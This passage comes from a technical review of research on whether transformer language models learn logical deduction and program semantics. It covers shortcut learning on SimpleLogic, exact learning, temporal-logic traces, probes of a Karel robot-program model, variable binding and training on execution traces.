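| 3 | dull, quaint, combative, elegant, mean | If friendly, then dull |

The proof has depth 3 because the query appears in the third round. By then the procedure has drawn 12 conclusions, although the proof needs only three of them. For an unprovable query, the procedure would have to continue until it could draw no new conclusions.

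### Rules stated in English

In 2020, transformers appeared able to learn deduction. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained RoBERTa, a transformer already trained on ordinary text, on short English problems generated by a program. In one, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true. On new problems with a reasoning depth of up to 5, the network was right 99.2% of the time. A network trained only up to depth 3 scored 97.6% at depth 5, but one trained up to depth 2 scored 37.2%. Clark and colleagues described their networks as limited "soft theorem provers" and left open whether the networks were really reasoning.

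One of the researchers' own checks gave reason for doubt. They took statements that the network had correctly judged true and, for each one, deleted a sentence that every proof needed. The answer should then change to false, but in 19% of about 20,500 such cases the network still answered "true". Familiar language also helped more than it should have. When the researchers replaced every word with a random one, which leaves the logic unchanged, and retrained the network, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%.

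### The same problems sampled in two ways

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim on SimpleLogic, a fixed space of problems they created without variation in language. Each problem has 5 to 30 predicates from a vocabulary of 150 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as predicates, one to three premises per rule, and a depth of at most 6. They used BERT, an earlier transformer on which RoBERTa is based.

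They first proved that a 12-layer BERT can solve all these problems, by choosing its weights by hand:

1. The first layer stores each rule as a vector with slots for three premises and a conclusion. Each slot holds a code for the predicate and a truth value. Dummy premises that are always true fill any empty slots, and a fact becomes a rule with only dummy premises.
2. Attention compares each premise with the conclusions of all the rules. The premise gets a value of at least 0.8 if a matching conclusion is already true, and at most 0.2 otherwise.
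3. The small network after it adds the three values and marks the rule's conclusion as true if the sum reaches 2.4. Three true premises always reach it, while two true premises and a false one reach at most 2.2.

Each layer after the first performs one round of forward chaining. The finished network solved every problem up to depth 10, so lack of capacity does not explain a trained BERT's failures on SimpleLogic.

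Training BERT on problems chosen uniformly from the whole space would not be useful, because over 99.99% of them would have 30 predicates and 120 rules. The researchers therefore wrote two generators. The rule-first generator randomly chooses how many predicates, facts and rules to include, generates them at random, and then computes whether the query is provable. The label-first generator randomly decides which predicates are true, then generates facts and rules consistent with those choices. Either generator can produce any problem in the space, and the correct procedure for solving the problems is the same for both. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

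| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first, altered | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

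At depth 6, the accuracy of a network trained on rule-first problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3% when it was tested on label-first problems. Training on both kinds did not prevent such drops. A network trained this way scored 95.6% on the same mixture of problems, but 55.2% after the researchers adjusted the label-first generator to give queries more alternative proofs.

The rise in accuracy between depth 2 and depth 6 for the network trained on label-first problems is not evidence of better reasoning. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) breaks down its rule-first test set by answer, and about 76% of the queries at depth 6 are unprovable. Always answering "false" would therefore score higher than the network's 69.2%.

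Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That is right if reasoning means carrying out the full procedure, but BERT scored 99.3% on unfamiliar problems at depth 2, so it was not merely guessing. It appears to have learned a method that works for short proofs and to rely heavily on statistical shortcuts for long ones.

### Why the number of rules gives the answer away

Adding a rule to a problem can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, because any existing proof still works. Other things being equal, a query is therefore more likely to be provable when there are more rules. This correlation comes from a property of logic called monotonicity, not from carelessness in building the dataset. In the rule-first data, 49.9% of queries are provable when there are 38 rules and 92.7% when there are 80. A network can do much better than chance by counting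 the rules without applying any of them.

To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-first data in which half the queries were provable at every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the network trained on the original data scored 88.3% on this balanced version, compared with 95.5% on the original. A network trained on the balanced version scored 97.0% on the original problems, so the balanced problems were not simply harder to learn from. It also scored 68.1% on label-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the network trained on the original data. Counting rules was therefore only part of what BERT had learned, since removing this shortcut left most of the gap between rule-first and label-first scores.

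Other features give the answer away too. More facts make a query likelier to be provable, and longer rules make it less likely, because a rule with three premises is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. Combining features makes the prediction stronger:

| Feature of a rule-first problem | Provable queries | Problems to generate for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| Also an average rule length of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 |
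| Also exactly 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If 99.1% of queries are provable, a balanced sample can keep the 0.9% that are not and an equal number of provable ones, which is 1.8% of the total, or one problem in 55.6. Balancing only the number of rules, up to 80, required generating 5.6 million problems. Zhang and colleagues judge it infeasible to remove every feature, since features can be combined endlessly.

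The argument is convincing about filtering, but Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, edit each problem instead. For example, they may remove a rule that the proof needs and add a useless rule with the same conclusion, which reverses the answer but barely changes the counts. This only doubles the data, and in rule-first problems it cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. They acknowledge that subtler features can survive.

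Their measurements also help explain why the shortcuts fail. In their rule-first data, problems with more facts are somewhat more likely to have a provable query (a correlation of 0.123), as monotonicity suggests. In their label-first data, the correlation is −0.171. Monotonicity determines the sign of the correlation only when everything else about the problems stays the same, and a different generator changes other things too.

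### Training on single proof steps

Enström and colleagues asked whether a network would avoid the shortcuts if it had to produce proofs. They repeated the BERT experiment, with much the same result, and then trained BART, a transformer of similar size that generates text, in two ways. One version wrote the whole proof followed by "true" or "false". The other wrote only the next rule to apply. A conventional program then checked that the rule applied, added its conclusion to the facts, and gave the network the updated problem. This cycle repeated until the network wrote "true" or "false".

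The version that wrote whole proofs still depended on how its training problems were generated. After training on label-first problems, it recognised only about 3% of the provable queries in rule-first problems of depth 6. Its overall accuracy on those problems was 76.5%, above BERT's 69.9% in the same study, because it answered "false" almost every time and most of the deep queries were false.

With single steps and the checking program, accuracy was at least 99.25% at every depth, whichever generator produced the training and test problems. Over 99% of the proofs contained no faulty or missing step. The most common error was writing a rule that was not in the problem, often by dropping a premise or substituting a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless". BART had learned from ordinary text that such words are nearly interchangeable, which is useful in translation, but swapping them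 in a logic problem is an error.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in steps. Splitting the proofs gave the single-step network nearly four million training examples, far more than there were whole proofs. The network that wrote whole proofs was also poorly trained. After training on rule-first problems, it got 16% of them wrong even at depth 0, where it only had to look up the query among the facts. The single-step network also had to find only one applicable rule at a time, while the program kept track of everything proved so far, so it never had to perform a long deduction.

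In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a ten-layer transformer to write out forward chaining without a program to check or update anything. After each step, the network rewrote the complete list of facts for use in the next step. Trained on rule-first problems alone, it scored 1.0 on new rule-first problems and 0.999 on label-first ones. The problems were smaller, with at most 20 predicates and 40 rules, but had the same maximum depth of 6. A suitable format and a continuous supply of new training problems can therefore be enough without a checking program, at least for problems of this size.

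### Deduction without written steps

BERT had to answer in a single pass. Vompa and Tammet tried to make single-pass answering work with eight-layer networks, which they trained on rule-first problems and tested on label-first ones. Averaged over many configurations, training the same network to write proofs as well as direct answers raised the accuracy of its direct answers by 18.9 percentage points. Removing the causal mask, so that the network could attend to the whole problem at once, added 8.4 points.

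The edited problems, which removed a shortcut, added 7.1 points when the network was also learning to write proofs. Without proof writing, they made no clear difference (−0.6 points), because removing a shortcut does not help a network that has not found a better method.

With all three changes, eight-layer networks still reached only 62% accuracy on label-first problems of depth 6. At 128 layers, direct answers became as reliable as written proofs for problems up to depth 6, the limit in training. Written proofs remained better on deeper problems. The hand-built BERT shows that the architecture can handle depth 10 with 12 layers, about a tenth as many as the trained networks needed for depth 6. The inputs also marked every symbol as a fact, premise or conclusion, so the networks did not have to parse them.

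Probes gave some evidence of how the networks reached the answer. When every rule had three premises, probes could read the answer to a problem of depth d after about d layers, which is consistent with one round of forward chaining per layer. When every rule had one premise, it took only about log₂ d layers. A network can do this by merging "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C", much as the networks in the permutation experiments merged pairs of moves. Merging rules with several premises produces rules with even more premises, and their number can grow exponentially. Under standard complexity assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve problems with such rules at every depth without writing out intermediate steps.

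### Is average accuracy the wrong target?

Because of failures like BERT's, György and colleagues propose aiming for exact learning, a term that goes back to Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s. Ordinary training minimises the average error on examples from some distribution, but a rule of logic has to hold for every input. An exact learner must end up with a function that is correct on all inputs, which is the same as being correct under every possible way of sampling them.

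They show how far apart the two goals can be with a task that compares two numbers in binary. One rule answers yes if the first number is at least as large as the second, and another answers yes only if it is larger. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. Suppose that two rules disagree on a fraction p of the inputs, and that a learner sees n random examples. The argument then runs as follows:

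1. The sample contains no input on which the rules disagree with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np.
2. If n is at most 1/(2p), this probability is at least one half.
3. In such a sample the labels are the same under both rules, so the learner gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.
4. The probabilities of failing under each rule therefore add up to at least one half, so under one of the rules the learner fails at least a quarter of the time.

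For random 50-bit numbers, p is 2⁻⁵⁰, and the learner needs about 560 trillion examples. Yet a learner that settles on the wrong rule errs on only about one in 10¹⁵ random pairs, so its average accuracy is almost perfect.

A learner could avoid this problem by preferring the correct rule, but standard training doesn't give a transformer that preference. Swapping 0 with 1 throughout the inputs, and "yes" with "no", turns each rule into the other. A transformer classifier with the usual random starting weights treats these symbols alike, so the two rules are equally hard for it to learn.

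The theorem is sound, but it is stronger evidence against random sampling than against learning from examples. A single pair of equal numbers in the training set is enough to distinguish the two rules. György and colleagues themselves prove that 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough to learn any such linear classifier on d-bit inputs, if the learner places its boundary as far as possible from the examples. For two 50-bit numbers, that is 202 examples. Writing out the steps is another way to avoid the problem, and Papazov and colleagues' controllers for binary addition are good evidence that gradient descent can learn exact rules.

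SimpleLogic supports the argument only in part. BERT failed on a large share of the problems from a second generator, not one input in a quadrillion, so an ordinary average over those problems was enough to expose the failure. The argument does explain why adding the second generator's problems to the training data didn't settle whether BERT had learned the rules, since the network could still fail on problems from a third generator.

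Training with the usual loss can also move a network away from an exact solution. György and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the SimpleLogic researchers, in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logical task exactly and lost that solution through further training. Abudy and colleagues saw the same kind of drift in networks that started out counting correctly.

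Exactness is very hard to confirm by testing. György and colleagues evaluated their own network on 2,048 problems of each kind, so a score of 0.999 means two or three errors. Even if the score of 1.0 means no errors, the true error rate could still be about one in 700. When the problem is already in a formal language, a proof assistant can check every step, so the network no longer has to be exact. György and colleagues reply that most problems arrive in ordinary language, and that a network that translates them into formal language can also make mistakes.

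### Reasoning models and longer proofs

Large language models that write out their reasoning handle problems as deep as SimpleLogic's fairly well. Vompa and Tammet found that Qwen 3, an open model with about 30 billion weights, was right more than 90% of the time on both kinds of problem up to depth 6. When the open models they tested had to answer directly, their accuracy on label-first problems fell to chance from depth 2 onwards.

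*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) extended the test to depth 22. Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Its rules can contain variables, as in "p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) hold", so a model also has to keep the names in the right order. Each program comes with one query that can be proved and one that can't because a single fact is missing. Both queries share the same rules and facts, so a model can't tell them apart by counting rules or facts.

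The researchers tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of these. All eight were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but most were close to chance (50%) beyond depth 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. It stayed accurate up to depth 16 but scored 67% at depth 20.

Depth is a misleading measure of the size of these problems because the proofs branch. A typical program of depth 22 has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, and fills 62,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Most of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so a full proof would barely have fitted, and several wrote fewer than 20,000. The collapse at the greatest depths is therefore weak evidence about whether the models have learned the rule. The errors at depth 10 are stronger evidence, because a typical program there has only 95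 rules and 268 facts.

Deeper problems are also longer, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment in which queries of different depths shared the same programs. The table gives the average percent accuracy of four open models.

| Depth | Separate programs: tokens | Separate programs: accuracy | Shared programs of 2,604 tokens: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
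| 6 | 690 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Both depth and program length affect accuracy. At depth 0 the model only has to check whether the query is among the facts, but it still got about one case in seven wrong when the program was long. So some of the apparent failures of deduction are probably failures to find a fact.

As the problems grew, most of the stronger models answered "unprovable" increasingly often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open model in the test, wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, each time claiming that the program lacked something it contained. It correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable queries, but only 11% of its explanations named the missing fact. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries and named the missing fact for 34 of them. The count of 34 is less certain because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's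 reasoning, and 14 of the 84 summaries contained no reasoning.

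## Temporal logic and robot programs: learning what symbols mean

Even perfect deduction would not show that a network has learned what formulas mean, since it can apply modus ponens by matching their shapes. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form, the observable marks of a language such as written words, cannot learn meaning, however much data it has. They defined meaning as the relation between those marks and something outside them, such as what a speaker intends. One of their examples was a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but with no compiler and no program's inputs or outputs, which they thought could not reasonably be expected to run a program.

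Temporal logic and simple programming languages have exact definitions of meaning, so researchers can compute the right answer and look for it in a network's output or internal activity. With English, people can disagree about what would count as having learned the meaning.

### Formulas about time

Linear temporal logic describes sequences that go on for ever, and engineers use it to specify how hardware and software should behave. At each position in a sequence, every variable is either true or false. The logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

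- "next p" is true if p is true at the following position.
- "p until q" is true if q is true now or at some later position, and p is true at every position before that one.
- "eventually p" is true if p is true now or at some later position.
- "always p" is true if p is true now and at every later position.

The temporal logic formula "always (request implies eventually grant)" requires every request to lead to a grant. A trace is a sequence of states, and it satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first position. The meaning of a formula is the set of all traces that satisfy it.

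Take the formula "(b until a) and (a until not a)". Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, give two traces that satisfy it, one from a conventional solver and one from a transformer. (The first author is Christopher Hahn. Michael Hahn proved the earlier results on sensitivity.)

| Trace from | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
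| Solver | a false, b true | a true | anything |
| Transformer | a true | a false | anything |

The solver and the transformer produce different traces, and both are correct. The solver sets a to false immediately, which satisfies the second half of the formula, and b then has to hold until a becomes true. The transformer sets a to true immediately, which satisfies the first half, and then sets a to false.

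### Correct answers that differ from the solver's

Hahn and colleagues built their main dataset from 55 patterns that are common in specifications, joining up to eight of them with "and" to make each formula. The solver turned each formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the satisfying traces, then picked one of those traces. This produced about 1.66 million formula-trace pairs, and 80% of them were used for training. The dataset gave only one solution per formula, so training treated any other answer as an error, even a correct one.

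The table gives percentages. Size is the number of symbols in a formula.

| Training formulas | Test formulas | Same trace as the solver | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, size up to 126 | New ones of the same kind | 69.1 | 96.8 |
| Patterns, size up to 126 | Patterns, size up to 254, on which the solver ran out of time | – | 83 |
| Random, size up to 35 | New ones of the same kind | 83.8 | 98.5 |
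| Random, size up to 35 | Random, size 35 to 50 | 67.6 | 92.2 |
| Random, size up to 126 | Patterns, size up to 126 | 1.0 | 24.7 |
| Patterns, size up to 126 | Random, size up to 126 | 0.5 | 38.5 |

In the first row, about nine in ten of the answers that differed from the solver's were still correct. Some may be imperfect imitations of the solver's answer that were correct by luck, because many traces satisfy a formula that imposes few conditions. But luck should help less with longer formulas, which join more patterns and so impose more conditions. On those, the match with the solver fell much more than the share of correct answers did. The network had therefore learned something about which traces satisfy a formula, as well as how the solver tends to write them.

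The result in the second row comes from 5,704 formulas for which the solver found no trace within 60 seconds. Some of them may have no satisfying trace, in which case no answer could have been correct. Hahn and colleagues suggest using a network to propose traces and a program to check them, since checking a trace is much easier than finding one. They do not claim that transformers are generally better than conventional solvers.

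Accuracy on larger formulas depended on how the positions of symbols were encoded. For the fourth row, Hahn and colleagues used an encoding that gives each symbol's place in the formula's tree structure. Accuracy dropped significantly with ordinary position numbers. It also dropped in propositional logic, where the task was to find truth values that make a formula true. On formulas larger than those in training, the network was right 86.1% of the time with tree positions and 75.7% without them. Since the tree encoding gives the network part of the syntax, these results show that the network can extend the meaning of the operators to larger formulas when it has that help.

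The last two rows are harder to interpret. Almost none of the correct answers matched the solver's, and Hahn and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the semantics rather than patterns in the solver's answers. But the networks also failed on 60 to 75% of these formulas, which came from a different generator. A network that could reliably apply the full semantics would not fail that often just because the generator changed. BERT's accuracy on deduction problems also fell when the generator changed.

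Part of the drop on patterns may come from having to satisfy several at once. The network trained on random formulas solved 81.8% of the 55 patterns when given them one at a time. If it had the same success rate on each pattern in a combination, and the patterns didn't interact, it would satisfy seven together about 24% of the time. Having to satisfy several patterns at once can't explain the drop in the other direction, from patterns to random formulas.

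The task also mixes two abilities. Checking a trace requires only knowing what the formula means, but finding one requires a search, which can be very hard. A network that has learned the meaning of every operator may therefore still give a wrong trace because its search failed. All the networks failed on one formula that Hahn and colleagues wrote, although it needs only a small search. The formula requires a to stay true until each of four things has happened: b and c are both true, only b is true, only c is true, and neither is true. A trace can do this in four positions. One network's trace made b and c both true, then both false, then both true again, and left the rest open. Most of the networks could solve a similar formula with two conditions instead of four.

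### A robot program with hidden steps

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for representations of program meaning inside a language model. They used Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version has five operations: move forward one square, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Moving has no effect if an obstacle is ahead.

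They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each on five random 8×8 grids. Each training text consisted of the five input grids with their output grids, written out square by square, followed by the program. A transformer with 350 million weights learned to predict the next symbol of these texts. The texts showed where the robot started and finished but not where it was in between.

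For the test, the researchers gave the model new sets of five input and output grids and let it write a program. A program counted as correct if it turned all five inputs into their outputs. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct. Jin and Rinard divide the training run into three phases:

| Part of training | Their name for it | Programs the model wrote | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
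| First half | Babbling | Highly repetitive | About 10% |
| 50 to 75% | Syntax acquisition | Increasingly varied | Rising from 10 to 25% |
| Last quarter | Semantics acquisition | About as varied as before | Rising from 25 to over 90% |

At one point in the first phase, the model answered every test with the same program, which repeated "pick up a marker" nine times. The name of the second phase is a little misleading, because the researchers only let the model write program symbols, so every program it wrote was well formed from the start. In that phase, the model got better at estimating how likely each operation was.

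In the second half of training, the model's programs also became shorter on average than the ones used to generate the test grids, and more of them were correct. As with the temporal formulas, the network found correct answers that differed from those in its training data.

### Reading the robot's position

Jin and Rinard then used probes to test whether the model's internal activity contained the robot's intermediate states. While the model wrote a program, they ran the same program on the input grids and recorded three features after each operation: which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting square, and whether an obstacle was ahead. They trained probes of three sizes to predict these features from the model's activity, averaged over its layers. The score is the geometric mean of the accuracies on the three features.

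At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2%, a small network with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%. The scores were lowest in the second phase and then rose with the share of correct programs. In this experiment the "current" state is the state after the operation the model is about to write, so a probe can't do well unless the activity also contains information about that operation.

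The scores also include some easy cases. After one operation, for example, the robot is usually still on its starting square, so a probe can predict its position fairly well without any information about the program. Direction is a better test because a random guess among the four directions would be right only 25% of the time. The largest probe predicted the direction correctly 87 to 89% of the time for states reached after one to five operations.

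Those early states also help test whether the model relied on memory. Every program in training had at least six operations, so the model could not simply have memorized the results of programs with five or fewer from the output grids in its training data. Jin and Rinard did find some signs of recall, since the linear probe's accuracy on direction rose from 51.5% at five operations to 59.9% at six.

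They also report that the model represents states further ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. The largest probe scored 77.3% for the state two operations ahead. Assuming that the current state will not change would score 75.6%, although that method has the advantage of using the exact current state.

### Changing what the operations mean

A probe's success has another possible explanation. The model's activity might contain only the input grid and a list of the operations so far, and the probe might learn to run the program itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. An untrained network would not be a good control for it, because the hypothesis says that the trained model has learned to keep a useful record. They tested it as follows:

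1. Keep the trained model, the programs it wrote and its recorded activity exactly as they are.
2. Give the operations new meanings. In a version called "flip", turning right and turning left change places. In a version called "adversarial", all five operations change. For example, "turn right" now moves the robot forward, and "move" turns it left.
3. Run the same programs from the same input grids under the new meanings, and record the robot's new states.
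4. Train new probes to predict the new states from the original activity.
5. Compare their scores with those of the original probes.

Suppose a robot facing north runs "turn right, move" with no obstacles nearby:

| Meanings | Direction at the end | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original | East | One square east |
| Flip | West | One square west |
| Adversarial | West | One square north |

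If the activity contained only a list of operations, a probe could learn to interpret the list under one set of meanings about as easily as under another. If it contained the robot's real state, a probe for the new meanings would have to work out the new state from the old one, which is harder. The scores for the current state were:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
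| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the adversarial meanings. This is good evidence that the activity contains more than a record of the program, but it doesn't show that the record is absent. The robot's real state often doesn't determine its adversarial state. For example, picking up a marker on an empty square changes nothing under the original meanings but turns the robot right under the adversarial ones. The largest probe's 76.1% on the adversarial meanings therefore probably depends on the probe itself interpreting a list of operations that the activity also contains. The same ability could account for much of its 82.3% on the original meanings.

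The adversarial version may also be inherently harder. Four of its five operations turn the robot, compared with two in the original, so the robot's direction changes more often. This can't easily explain the whole gap, because the gap was close to zero in the second phase of training and grew only as the model began to write correct programs. The flip version is a fairer comparison, because it has as many turning operations as the original and the robot's path is a mirror image of the original path unless there are obstacles. Its gaps are smaller, ranging from 5.9 points for the linear probe to 1.7 for the largest probe.

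Jin and Rinard also replaced the output grids with empty ones and had the model read the original programs, a kind of input it had never seen in training. Probes for the program state one operation earlier still did better with the original meanings than with the adversarial ones, by 9.1 points for the linear probe and 4.8 for the largest. But the advantage over the flip version was only 0.7 and 0.1 points. The evidence that the model can follow a program without knowing its output is therefore weaker than the main result. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) applies the idea of changed meanings to large language models by altering the rules stated in their input.

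### Do the grids count as form?

Jin and Rinard conclude that language models trained only to predict the next symbol can model the semantics of a programming language. This does not refute Bender and Koller's claim about form alone, because the training data also included output grids, which show what the programs do. Hahn and colleagues likewise paired each formula with a trace that satisfies it, which is an example of its meaning.

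If Jin and Rinard had trained the model on their random programs without any grids, "turn left" and "turn right" would have occurred equally often in the same contexts, and no learner could have worked out which was which. Bender and Koller are clearly right about a corpus like that.

They also considered a case closer to this experiment, accepting that a learner might acquire meaning from programs accompanied by unit tests, which state the result a program should give for a particular input. But they thought the learner's developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model is a good counterexample to that condition. It learned the connection between operations and their effects by predicting text, even though it received grids as just more strings of symbols and nothing in its design marked which symbols were operations and which were effects.

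The disagreement is then partly about what counts as form. The grids are text, but they record the effects of programs. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a network can learn what operations do from symbols that describe their effects, without being told which symbols those are. The amount of such text also matters. Jin and Rinard supplied five complete input-output examples for every program, far more than most code comes with.

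A second limit is that the programs are simple. The original Karel has loops and conditional statements, but Jin and Rinard removed both, so each operation produces exactly one new state. No program in the experiment has more than ten operations. Following the robot's turns is much like Cycle Navigation with a ring of four places. Transformers do well on that task at lengths seen in training but badly at longer ones. Jin and Rinard did not test programs longer than those in training, so their results don't show whether the model learned rules that work at any length.

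### From readable to used

A probe shows that information is present in a network's activity, but the network may not use it. In Jin and Rinard's experiment, the probe scores and the share of correct programs rose together, but many things improve together during training. A stronger test is to alter the activity, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did in 2023 with a transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When they changed the activity that represented the positions of the pieces, the transformer's next moves fitted the altered board.

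Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, applied this kind of test to programs. Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 each set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last queries the value of one variable. If a program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. The chain of assignments that leads to the answer has up to four steps, and other lines contain irrelevant assignments. A 12-layer transformer trained on 450,000 programs answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

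This network also learned in three phases. At first it had only learned to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it began to give the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This worked fairly well because the generator tended to start long chains near the top of the program. Much later, accuracy rose to 99% as the network learned to follow the chain.

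To find out how, Wu and colleagues copied activity between two runs, as Li, Guo and Andreas did in their permutation experiments. The two runs differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. In most programs, the places where copying changed the answer moved from one assignment in the chain to the next in successive layers. The network was therefore using the values it had stored.

But the network still used the earlier shortcut. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, it often sent the digit to the end of the program without following the chain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network had built the general method on top of the shortcut and overrode the shortcut only when necessary. Ahuja and colleagues likewise found that networks following a hierarchical rule still contained a linear one. In programs with four-step chains, Wu and colleagues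 could not trace the digit past the second assignment, so their account of the mechanism is incomplete.

### Training on execution traces

Another way to teach a network what programs do is to train it on execution traces, which list the values of a program's variables after each line has run. Suppose a function sets y to 1 and then, for i = 0, 1 and 2, adds y × i to y. The trace shows y as 1 at first, then as 1, 2 and 6 after the three additions. Traces give the model the intermediate states that it had to infer with the robot, and the programs can contain loops and branches.

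Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions for *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, in several ways and tested it on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions whose output the model has to predict. The model reached 49.3% accuracy when trained on outputs alone and up to 79.7% when trained to write the execution trace before the output.

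One version of the model received only the current state at each step and generated the next one. It got 96.3% of individual steps completely right, compared with 10.6% for the same model without this training. Errors build up over a run, so at this rate a run of about eight steps would be completely right 73% of the time, close to the 73.3% that this version scored on whole functions.

On some much longer runs, errors hardly built up. The same version simulated a program for a four-bit binary counter through 14,055 consecutive steps without a mistake. It was right for eight of the nine inputs tested, while a model that kept the whole history of the run in its context was right for four. The counter has only 16 values, so most of those steps repeat a few kinds of update. The result still fits the earlier evidence that transformers do much better when they can read the previous state from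 their own output instead of searching a long text for it.

Knowing more about how programs execute did not clearly make the model better at writing them. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, it solved 56.7% of problems at the first attempt without traces in its training on code, and between 53.7% and 58.5% with them, depending on the type of trace. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suggest that such tests may not depend much on knowing a program's exact state.

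Meta has since used traces on a much larger scale. Its FAIR CodeGen Team released Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025), which has 32 billion weights and was trained on Python traces and on records of agents working in software environments. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that the traces came from more than 120 million functions. It also trains models to predict the next state after a debugger command, such as stepping into a function.

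*Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey, reports tests in which the traces and software environments in Code World Model's training data improved performance on other tasks. This is more encouraging than Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' result, but because the data combined the two, the improvement may not have come from the traces. The other studies that Rahmani (2026) reviews in *Debugging Code World Models* had mixed results. Some found little benefit from traces, and one found that they could make performance worse.

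Rahmani also examined Code World Model's errors. The model correctly predicted the output of 85.0% of the CruxEval functions, and 73% of its wrong predictions involved strings of text, although strings made up only 46% of the outputs. To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. With five nested functions on numbers, lists and five other types of data, the model was right in all 70 cases. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for two nested functions to 25% for five.

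This fall is larger than accumulated errors alone would cause. The model was right 95.3% of the time on the string functions individually, so it should have got five in a row right about 79% of the time. Rahmani blames the way language models divide text into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token on their own but are divided differently inside "a-.-.b", so the model may fail to find them. This is plausible, but Rahmani did not test it by training a model that reads single characters. If it is right, the model may have learned what the functions do and still fail because it can't identify the characters they act on.

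Rahmani's other test used permutations of five variables, written as lines of Python. Code World Model wrote out each command and the resulting values, and its accuracy collapsed on sequences of more than 64 commands. Most failures began when it miscopied the next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps, or about one error in 1,200 updates. It had learned the update rule almost perfectly but could not reliably find its place in a long list of similar commands. Kraus and colleagues identified the same obstacle to extending a chain of thought.

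### Programs that the model is still editing

The robot programs were complete after at most ten operations, but coding agents change large programs over many steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the internal activity of two open models during 22,714 attempts at real software tasks. They trained linear probes to predict whether the current version of the program passed its tests. The best probe scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it always ranks a passing version above a failing one. Probes also predicted the result of later edits better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead.

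Silva and colleagues used a weaker control than Jin and Rinard's. They retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the scores fell to 0.5. This shows that the model's activity contains information about the program's success, but not that the model has worked out what the program does. Agents run tests and read the results, so a probe could be detecting a recent test report. It could also detect signs that a task is easy, which would help it predict success many steps ahead. Since a typical attempt had 52 steps but only two edits, the program may well be unchanged 25 steps later.

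## Grammars and altered languages described in a prompt

The robot-program model and the coding agents learned their programming languages in training. A user can also write the rules of an unfamiliar language into a prompt and ask a large language model to follow them, so the model doesn't have to infer them from examples. It can still lose track of its place in the rules, stop applying them and guess, or give familiar symbols their usual meanings instead of the ones given in the prompt.

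### Does the grammar generate the string?

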